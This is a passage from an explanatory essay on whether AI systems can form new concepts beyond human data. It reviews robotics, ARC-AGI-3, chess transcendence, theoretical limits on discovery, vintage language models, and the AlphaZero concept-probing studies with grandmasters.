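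Robots raise the same problem, because a robot that succeeds at a task may have improved in any of several ways. Rogers, in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, describes Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind demonstrated in July 2026. It controls a humanoid from legs to fingers, while the previous version mostly controlled the body from the waist up. It also runs robots with quite different bodies. Robots using it have fetched snacks, changed light bulbs and tied knots. As of late 2026, everyday chores such as folding laundry were still hard for robots in general. Kanishka Rao, an engineer on the project, says that a robot must understand its own body to do a backflip but must understand the world to scramble eggs.

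The traffic between concepts and robots has mostly gone the other way, from human data into the machines. Google's SayCan system is a simple example. A language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction, and a second network, trained on the robot's own experience, estimates whether the skill would work in the present situation. The system multiplies the two. With invented numbers for a spilled drink:

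| Skill | Useful, from the language model | Likely to work, from experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the sponge on the counter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The knowledge that sponges soak up drinks comes from text, while the robot's experience adds that it can reach this particular sponge. A later system, RT-2, combined both kinds of knowledge in a single network. When researchers asked it for something to use as a hammer, it chose a rock. Its knowledge of what makes a good hammer came largely from the web rather than from experience of hammering.

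Robot experience might still improve a model's concepts, but better performance on tasks would not prove it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, reviewed 105 papers on systems that combine language with action. When such a system improves, the reason may be better perception, more robot data or a better controller rather than a better connection between words and things. They add that placing language closer to motor control does not by itself ground it more firmly. One would expect a robot to correct a mistaken idea by observing an outcome and changing what it does next, but only 30 of the papers traced that process.

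Results on planning and movement suggest that the largest gap is in skill. In EmbodiedBench, one of the tests that Kadambi and colleagues review, multimodal models did well on high-level tasks and poorly on low-level control, and the best model averaged only 29 per cent. Similarly, Junghee Ryu, who runs a robotics company, says in Thorbecke's *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* (2026) that language models are very good at understanding their situation and planning, but cannot do jobs that need dexterity. A model that cannot tie a shoelace might still know a good deal about knots, just as a pianist whose hands have stiffened with age still knows what a scale is.

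Models trained for physical tasks can even do worse than general-purpose ones. On ECBench, which asks questions about first-person video, models built for embodied tasks scored about 21 to 35 per cent, while the general-purpose GPT-4o scored about 50. The models also differed in size and other training, so the result doesn't prove that robot data makes concepts worse. A fair test would train two copies of one model, one on robot data and the other on the same amount of ordinary video, and compare how well each judges things like which of two stems will snap first.

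Video models allow a partial comparison between learning by watching and learning by acting. V-JEPA 2, a successor to the model that detected impossible events, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This small amount of robot data was enough to turn what the model had learned from video into simple skills. It could plan movements for robot arms to pick up objects and put them down, in laboratories where it had not trained.

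### Acting without a body

LeCun said in the interview with Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. If he is right, a system with no physical body that acts only on a screen might gain much of the benefit of acting.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, tests this kind of learning. Each puzzle is a small game on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to try things, work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so random play scores badly. At launch, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

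By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives 79 per cent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In March, the scores could easily have been mistaken for a limit caused by the lack of a body. Eight months later they were near the maximum, although the models still had no bodies. The 30-point gap between Astra's two results also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

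To win such a game, a player must form, by acting, at least a temporary concept such as "the yellow square opens the door". That concept may differ from the one a person would form. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues examined this problem in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using an older style of puzzle in which the solver studies a few before-and-after grids and applies the same change to a new one. They asked models for both the answer and the rule behind it.

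When the grids came as text, with digits standing for colours, some models gave as many right answers as people. But their rules captured the intended idea far less often than people's did, and relied more on surface features. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, but a model keeps the shape with the highest digit. Its wrong rule still gives the right answer whenever the largest shape has the highest digit. When the grids came as pictures, the models gave far fewer right answers, though many of their rules did capture the intended idea. They often couldn't apply the right rule to the image. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overrate their abstractions with text and underrate them with pictures.

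That study tested models from 2025, and a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. It is somewhat harder to succeed at ARC-AGI-3 by accident, because each game has several levels, and a rule that happens to fit the first will usually fail on a later one. A player who is wrong about the yellow square also discovers the mistake when the door stays closed.

Software agents routinely get this kind of correction. When an agent runs a program it wrote, the result depends on the computer, not on what people have written about similar programs, so the agent can find mistakes in what it learned from people. Some researchers expect such experience to take AI systems beyond what they can learn from human data. It can also improve an ordinary concept, for instance by showing that a function does not behave as documented.

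An agent that acts in a digital world learns mostly about computers. It can also learn about cause and effect, hidden rules and the consequences of a bad plan, which carry over to many subjects. But it can't learn how hard to hold an egg unless someone builds a good simulation of eggs, which requires measurements of real eggs.

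## Does learning from human data confine a system to human concepts?

The best-known argument that AI systems need experience of their own is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but argue that imitation alone has not made systems superhuman in many important subjects and probably cannot. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people know, so no collection of human data contains them. According to Physics World, Silver also said in a talk in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge people already have does not explain how it could learn to solve problems for itself.

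Human feedback also limits a system. If an expert scores recipes by reading them, a model learns to write recipes that the expert expects to like, and it can't discover a better one that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would base the score on actual results, such as a report of how a cake tastes from somebody who has baked and eaten it. They call this a grounded reward. Even a system with no sense of taste could then find out that a strange combination of flavours works.

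Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained on human data will inherit errors that everyone shares. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by the spirits in things, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them. Silver and Sutton argue that without such checks, a system can only repeat what people already believe. One of their examples of a better approach is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software.

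Going beyond human knowledge could mean making fewer mistakes than any person, reaching a new conclusion, or forming a new concept. Silver and Sutton's argument covers all three, but human data may limit some more than others.

### How a model can beat its teachers

In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, roughly beginner level. The model reached a rating of about 1,500. They called this transcendence and explained it as a kind of majority vote.

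Suppose a chess position offers one good move and one tempting mistake, and each player independently finds the good move with probability *p*. For an odd number of players *n*, the probability that most of them find it is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where the sum is over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* players from *n*. With three players and a *p* of 0.6, this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 0.65.

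| Number of players | Majority is right if each player is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each player is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A model can get the same benefit without a vote. After training on many such games, it gives the good move a probability of about 0.6. It plays no better than the average player if it chooses moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, but it makes the majority's choice every time if it always chooses the most probable move. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the good move's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), or about 0.98.

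This fails when most players fall for the same mistake, as the last column of the table shows. The majority is then almost always wrong, and a model that follows it will be wrong too. Zhang's team found that whether a model beat its teachers depended on variety in the training data. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 did, but a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not.

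A majority vote can remove errors, but it doesn't create a concept. Suppose 100 astronomers before Copernicus each measured the position of Mars with a small independent error. The average of their measurements would be about ten times as accurate as a single one, but they would all still believe that Mars circles the Earth. Someone has to think of a better concept, though more accurate measurements can help, as Tycho Brahe's helped Kepler.

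Human data can also imply conclusions that nobody has drawn. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and numb, tend to have viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help with Raynaud's, and a later trial gave the idea some support. Mathematics is an extreme case, since a page of axioms implies every theorem that anyone could prove from them.

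The ceiling argument is therefore too strong if it means that nothing new can come out of human data. But Swanson reached his conclusion using only concepts that doctors already had, such as blood, viscosity and fish oil. A system could draw many such conclusions without forming a new concept.

### Two proposed limits on discovery

Two papers from 2026 try to state the limits on discovery mathematically. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Good–Turing method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a botanist records 100 flowers in a meadow, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The method estimates that the next flower has about a 20/100 chance of belonging to a species the botanist has not yet recorded.

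They apply the same reasoning to facts. The monofact rate, *μ*, is the number of statements that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, *N*. A high rate suggests that many true statements are still missing from the data. Earlier work had used this to explain why models make things up, since a model that goes beyond its data will produce falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries also have to come from beyond the data. They define a frontier of new statements that the data makes plausible but does not settle, each with a probability between *α* and *β* of being true. With probability 1 − *δ*, the expected share of the model's output that consists of discoveries is at most

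*β* (*μ* + CE + √(3 ln(3/*δ*) / *N*))

CE is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies of true statements. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training statements appear only once, the model is perfectly calibrated, *β* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.05. The limit is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0 + 0.035), so discoveries can make up at most about 12 per cent of the output. The model should also produce at least one falsehood from the frontier for every discovery, because each statement there has at most an even chance of being true.

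To test the theory, they fine-tuned two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, then tested the models on formulas added to a materials database after the models' original training. Models trained on a larger share of these one-off combinations found more of the new formulas. The same happened when the models predicted small changes to DNA. More reasoning increased the number of discoveries but didn't remove the pattern. The pattern also held when every training set had the same number of different combinations, so variety alone doesn't explain it.

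This is useful evidence about how to choose training data, but three of the theory's assumptions limit what it implies for current systems. The first is that the model is calibrated. Pre-training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, but reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and may move the probabilities far from those frequencies. A large calibration error weakens the limit. If CE in the example were 0.8, the formula would give a limit of 0.52, which rules out nothing because discoveries could never exceed *β* (0.5) anyway.

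The theory also assumes that the training data is the system's only evidence, but a system that can check its guesses gets more evidence as it works. AlphaProof may try many false steps for each true one, but the checker rejects the false ones, so the ratio of falsehoods to discoveries applies to its guesses, not the proofs it reports. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that, while they were working on the paper, leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a result on the equations of fluid flow.

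The third assumption matters most for concepts. The theory starts with a fixed set of possible statements and defines a discovery as a true statement in that set that does not appear in the training data. A new concept makes new statements possible. Before anyone had the concept of a gene, for instance, no set of biological statements could include one about where a gene sits on a chromosome. A limit on how often a model picks true statements from a fixed set therefore doesn't limit its ability to form concepts that extend the set.

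Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, propose a stricter limit. They argue that a language model cannot reliably do a task that meets any of three conditions:

- It requires going outside the convex hull of the training data. If the data were pins on a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.
- It requires reasoning about causes that the model's statistical patterns do not capture.
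- It depends on information that did not exist when training ended.

Researchers tested this with one electrical experiment, a short circuit containing diodes. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program to generate the measurements, then compared its output with real measurements. The real readings departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms because each sensor had its own noise. In the model's data, the difference was about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms because the program had calculated one quantity from the other. Even when given the full experimental procedure, the model kept all the voltages below 0.3 volts, where the diodes make little difference.

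The experiment is a good reason not to treat invented measurements as data, but it is weak evidence of a limit on discovery. A physicist who had to write down the readings without building the circuit would also have to invent the noise, and might get it wrong.

The first condition also rules out too much. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun pointed out in 2021 that when data has many dimensions, new examples nearly always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, each described by 1,000 independent numbers. A new example from the same source has a 2/1,001 chance of falling outside the training set's range on a given number. The chance that it falls within the range on all 1,000 is (1 − 2/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent, so at least 86 per cent of new examples lie outside the hull. If models failed at everything outside it,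 they would fail at most ordinary tasks.

Kimuya and colleagues accept that a model could get past the horizon by using a physics simulator, but say it would then no longer be a pure language model. Many current systems run programs, use simulators and search for recent information. Even if Kimuya and colleagues are right about the limit, it applies to a language model working alone, and few people would set up a research system that way.

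### Can a model discover zero?

A more direct test for new concepts is to remove a concept from a model's training and see whether the model rediscovers it. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this with the number zero in *Nothing from Something*.

Their main model had 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. It first learned English from web text that the researchers had stripped of numerals and mathematical symbols. It then trained on 10,000 arithmetic problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero never appeared as a number to the left of the equals sign or as the whole answer, but the symbol 0 did appear in answers such as 10, so the model had seen it fill a place in a longer number. The Babylonians were at a similar stage when they used a symbol to mark an empty place in a number. According to the paper, more than 2,400 years passed between that stage and AD 628, when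 the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero as a number.

The model did not learn to solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, and more training on the other problems did not help. Models trained without English and one trained on unfiltered web text also failed. So did two open models with a billion parameters, when the researchers gave them new symbols so that they couldn't rely on arithmetic they had already learned.

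The researchers then added problems involving zero to the training set. With 64 of them, the main model got more than 60 per cent of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 per cent. It needed an average of 48.5 per cent fewer examples than a model of the same size that had not learned English.

Zeng and colleagues connect this with Susan Carey's account of how children learn numbers, in which children first learn number words as placeholders and only later work out what they mean. If language helps a machine in a similar way, training on human text might make it easier to form new concepts. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned the symbol faster because it had inherited part of the concept from people. The researchers had converted most numerals in the web text into words, so the model had probably read the word "zero" many times. The study also didn't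 compare language with other kinds of pre-training, which might have helped as well.

The failure to discover zero is also hard to interpret. When the researchers left out other digits instead, the models had about as much trouble with nine as with zero, and much less with middle digits such as four and five. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from having to go beyond the range of the other digits rather than from anything special about the concept of nothing.

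The models also had to answer without writing out any steps. A person might reason that the 0 in 10 means "no ones", and that taking three from three leaves nothing, so the answer should be 0. The researchers note that they did not test whether reasoning in steps would help. Their experiment shows that small models don't extend arithmetic to zero automatically, but not whether a much larger model could work it out.

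### Models that stop at a date

Zero is only one concept, and it is hard to remove every trace of it from English text. A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, which excludes many more concepts. Researchers can test whether the model arrives at ideas that people had later.

One of the largest such models is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. The twin did better on standard tests, even when the tests left out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numerical tasks.

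To test vintage models on new ideas, Levine and colleagues gave them a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The successful programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one that decoded it. It correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse operations. If so, talkie applied an old concept in an unfamiliar setting, since people understood inverse operations long before 1930.

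In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875. When they asked it about a computer, for which it had no suitable concept, it described one as a "hypertrophied lung", fitting the unknown word into the ideas of its time. A Victorian given only the word might also have guessed wrongly, though, so the answer doesn't show that the model couldn't have learned what a computer is from a good description.

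*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) comes closest of these experiments to testing conceptual change. De Bernardis wanted to know whether a model trained without the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun would produce it anyway. The shift from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred system is a convenient test because astronomers already had concepts of planets and orbits and mainly had to rearrange them, whereas the germ theory of disease required people to accept a new kind of thing.

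De Bernardis trained a model with 110 million parameters on general literature from which he had removed references to modern astronomy, then trained a copy further on pre-Copernican astronomy. Each model completed 112 sentence openings 15 times. The original mentioned a moving Earth in 8.3 per cent of its completions, and the copy in 5.7 per cent. Nearly all the completions were only partly coherent, and neither model developed a consistent Sun-centred account.

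Even these fragments may not be new ideas. Aristotle and Ptolemy both argued against the idea that the Earth moves, and the astronomy collection included works by both. The general literature also included fairly recent books, and De Bernardis acknowledges that the filter may have missed indirect references. He suggests that the model may have been too small to keep up an explanation over several sentences. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model could reach the Sun-centred theory.

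Researchers cannot avoid the problem of size simply by making a large modern model old-fashioned. De Bernardis trained a modern model with 7 billion parameters on the same early astronomy. The share of completions with premodern explanations rose from 35 to 65 per cent, but the model did not forget modern astronomy. In one completion, it explained in antique prose that the Sun appears to pass through the zodiac because the Earth moves. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a modern model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably remove later knowledge either.

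### Could a model have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues quote this much harder test but do not report attempting it. The test would not work with talkie, because physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by the time its training text ends.

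Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is better suited to a similar test. This family of models, with about 3.3 billion parameters, is trained first on old texts in general and then on old physics. Developers then train it to hold conversations and use reinforcement learning to encourage discoveries. But according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data includes some text from after 1900, so Hla made a separate version without it. The card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the basis for the project's physics reasoning models, lists further training on physics from before 1905. Those texts could include Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts. If a model trained on them suggested that light comes in packets, it might only be extending an idea in its training data.

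Text from after the cutoff also gets in by accident. Old books can have modern introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Despite a filter, talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later training can bring in modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. In a test of relativity, a judge trained on the theory might reward answers close to it, even if nobody intended this.

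A success would therefore need careful checking. It is also unclear how much of the concept the model would have to form for itself. Einstein had already published the central idea in 1907, that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. By 1911, Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry, and mathematicians had developed most of the tools for describing curved spaces. A model trained on text up to 1911 could have read all of this if the text included German and French, but talkie's training text is mostly English. Completing the theory from there was still extraordinarily difficult, but a cutoff of 1906 would better test whether a model can form the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

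Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models cannot come up with that idea. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that models have mastered finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot invent a new explanation when there is little data to suggest it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that he thinks a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. If he is right, anyone running Hassabis's test has to word the prompt carefully, because a hint about a person in a falling lift could turn a test of invention into a test of deduction.

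A vintage model's failure would prove little at the present size of these models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text, and leading companies train on more than ten trillion tokens. Such a model might have the right idea and still be unable to do the mathematics. A modern twin could help show whether the model lacked the idea or the mathematical ability. If the twin could not follow the derivation even when given Einstein's assumptions, the vintage model's failure would not be evidence that models can't form new concepts.

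Reinforcement learning might make up for some of the missing text. A vintage model could practise mathematics with a proof checker, which rewards correct reasoning without revealing any later physics. Researchers could then give it the astronomical measurements available in 1911, including a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. Some nineteenth-century astronomers attributed the drift to an undiscovered planet, and Einstein later explained it by the curvature of space and time. If the model gave Einstein's explanation, the researchers would still have to rule out that later text had leaked into its training data. A correct explanation based on an idea that no physicist had proposed would be stronger evidence, because the model could not have copied it.

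## Have artificial systems formed concepts that people lacked?

The general relativity test is still hypothetical, but artificial systems have gone beyond what people knew in board games and mathematics. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo astonished commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Neither success shows that a machine had a concept people lacked, since either could have come from familiar ideas alone.

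### Results, combinations and concepts

A new result is a fact that nobody had established before, such as a theorem or the strength of a particular move. Experts test for one by checking that it is correct and that nobody established it earlier. For example, the Hindustan Times reports that in November 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a theorem in a 79-page paper. It states that the standard equations of fluid flow allow a fluid that starts out calm to reach infinite speed without any outside force. To confirm a new result of this kind, experts have to check the proof and the statement it proves, but they don't have to ask whether its ideas are new.

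A new combination puts known ideas together in a way nobody had tried. The test is whether an expert can rebuild it from earlier work without adding a new idea. The Riemann hypothesis places nearly all the zeros of a certain function on a single line. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that more than two thirds of them lie there, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Claude's paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, builds on a 1973 argument that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and replaces that assumption with an inequality and Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem. Ye (2026) came close to running the test on this result in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*. Ye asked whether mathematicians could have reached it 26 years earlier by combining two older papers, and built a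 new proof from those papers. People apparently had the ideas they needed for the result decades before it was proved.

New concepts are harder to recognise. A concept can be new even if people can express it in old terms. Negative numbers, an example in the Hindustan Times, were a new concept that let people subtract three from two. Yet mathematicians can define −1 using only whole numbers, as the pair (2, 3), meaning "two take away three". Adding 4, or (4, 0), gives (6, 3), which is 3. Similarly, a fork in chess can be described as an attack on two pieces at once, but a player who has the concept spots forks at a glance and plans for them.

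A combination becomes a concept when a thinker starts to use it as a unit. A machine has formed a new concept if it uses that unit on more than one problem and people did not already have the concept.

### Human concepts in a self-taught player

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to explore how the game might continue. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games.

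AlphaZero is a good test of where human concepts come from because it never saw a human game. A network trained on captioned photographs may represent flowers only because people labelled them, but AlphaZero had no labels to copy. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked inside it for concepts that chess players use. They trained linear probes, which Gurnee and Tegmark later used to look for maps in language models, to predict such things as whether a player had a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) or how safe a king was.

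The probes could reconstruct many human concepts, often more accurately from the network's internal state than from the board itself, so the network must have computed something relevant to those concepts. Early in training, AlphaZero judged positions mostly by material (the pieces each side had left), as human beginners tend to do. King safety and mobility became important later. A second training run developed in much the same way, although neither run closely followed the history of human play.

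So a learner can arrive at many human abstractions without human examples, at least in a small world whose rules people wrote. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis more directly than agreement between models that share training data does. Learning without human examples also doesn't guarantee that a system will form alien concepts.

The probes' reconstructions were usually incomplete, so part of what AlphaZero had learned might have differed from human knowledge. The probes could not identify that part, because they require labelled examples and can only detect concepts that people have already defined. McGrath and colleagues also point out that probes measure correlation and do not show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves.

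### Searching for what players had missed

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) devised a way to search for concepts without using labels. They argued that there is usually a reason AlphaZero chooses one plan over another, and that this reason may appear as a direction in the network's internal states.

They took two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, and kept only positions where the two disagreed about the best move. (The stronger version would be expected to score 68 per cent in games between them, counting a draw as half a win.) This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with continuations it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector *v* that separates the two at every step *t*:

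minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v·z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v·z*⁻ₜ

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's internal state at step *t* of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ is its state at the same step of a rejected one. A vector of zeros would satisfy this condition, so a working version also has to require a margin. Minimising the sum keeps the vector simple by discouraging non-zero numbers that don't help. The following states are invented and have only two numbers each.

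| | Chosen continuation | Rejected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (2, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Step 2 | (4, 4) | (4, 2) |

The vector (0, 1) picks out the second number, which is higher in the chosen continuation at both steps (5 against 1, then 4 against 2). The vector (1, 1) also separates the two continuations, but the method selects (0, 1) because its entries add up to 1 instead of 2.

Schut and colleagues first checked that this approach could find concepts people already had. They fitted vectors to labelled positions and tested them on others. In the layer they relied on most, the vectors ordered positions correctly 99 per cent of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for features calculated by the chess engine Stockfish. When they shifted AlphaZero's internal state along the vector for a strategic theme,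 it solved more puzzles on that theme. This partly answers the worry about correlation, since it shows that the vectors can affect AlphaZero's choice of move.

Most of the vectors found without labels were of little use because they applied to only one position or represented something familiar. The researchers removed these with two filters.

The first filter tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that illustrated the concept, then chose a student: an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If the first student improved much more on the test positions, the candidate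 captured something that applied across positions. A student could learn from a small set of examples what would have taken at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary self-play. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games through the network. They counted the independent directions among the resulting states, a number called the rank. For instance, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

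| | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| The positions themselves | 730 | 728 |
| Last layer of the network's main part | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer that helps choose the move | 6,544 | 6,771 |

The positions were about equally varied, but AlphaZero's games produced 3 to 5 per cent more independent directions inside the network. To score a candidate *v*, the researchers tried to rebuild it from *k* directions *hᵢ* found in human games, then from *k* directions *aᵢ* found in AlphaZero's:

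novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖²

The weights *βᵢ* and *γᵢ* minimise the errors. A positive score means that the candidate can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games. The researchers kept a candidate only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of those that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

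The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. It compares games, but players may understand an idea and seldom have the chance or the courage to use it. It also relies on AlphaZero's representations of human games, which may differ from how a grandmaster thinks about them. If a candidate concept passes the filter, it rarely appears in human play, but finding out whether players lacked the idea requires testing them.

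### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues therefore gave puzzles to four grandmasters who were among the world's best players. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of right answers below are calculated from the paper's percentages and the number of puzzles in each round.

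| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the study was small, and the new puzzles may have been easier. It also had no second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison the researchers had made with the student networks. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might learn to distrust the natural move without learning any particular concept. But the scoring may have missed some learning, because grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

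The grandmasters' comments are more informative than the scores about what was new. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king position, so in one continuation White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew how to provoke weaknesses with a bishop. They think the new part may be sacrificing the queen for a long-term advantage instead of an immediate attack. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four puzzles and in two of the last four.

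The lesson failed in another case, which involved a concept about valuing space over material. The concept led AlphaZero to advance its pawns patiently while it was a pawn behind. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but not in a new puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn rules such as getting the king to safety early, and these rules make some plans hard to see. On this explanation, many of the discoveries are closer to new combinations of known concepts than to new concepts. The researchers use "super-human knowledge" to cover both new concepts and new ways of reasoning with what people already know.

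Still, AlphaZero may treat some of these combinations as units, as a player treats a fork. A single vector that carries over to new positions is some evidence that it does. The evidence that people lacked these combinations is weaker. None of the vectors is as far from earlier thinking as negative numbers were, but a few probably qualify as machine-unique concepts in a modest sense, because they combine familiar ideas in a way that players had not learned to recognise.

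### New words for machine concepts

A player who wanted to discuss the idea behind the provoked pawn and the queen sacrifice would need a name for it. Schut and colleagues did not need one because they taught through examples, though they acknowledge that some machine knowledge may require new language. Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, developed this point in a 2025 paper with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos. They argue that people cannot understand AI with existing words alone, since familiar words already have human meanings. They propose coining new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

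Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary, training only the vector for each new word. One word controlled how long the model's answers were, and another made its answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these experiments show how to attach a word to something a model can do, but not that the model has a concept people lack. If the method also worked for an unfamiliar concept, people could use the word in many situations and gradually learn what it covers, much as children learn "fair" long before they can define it.

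### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

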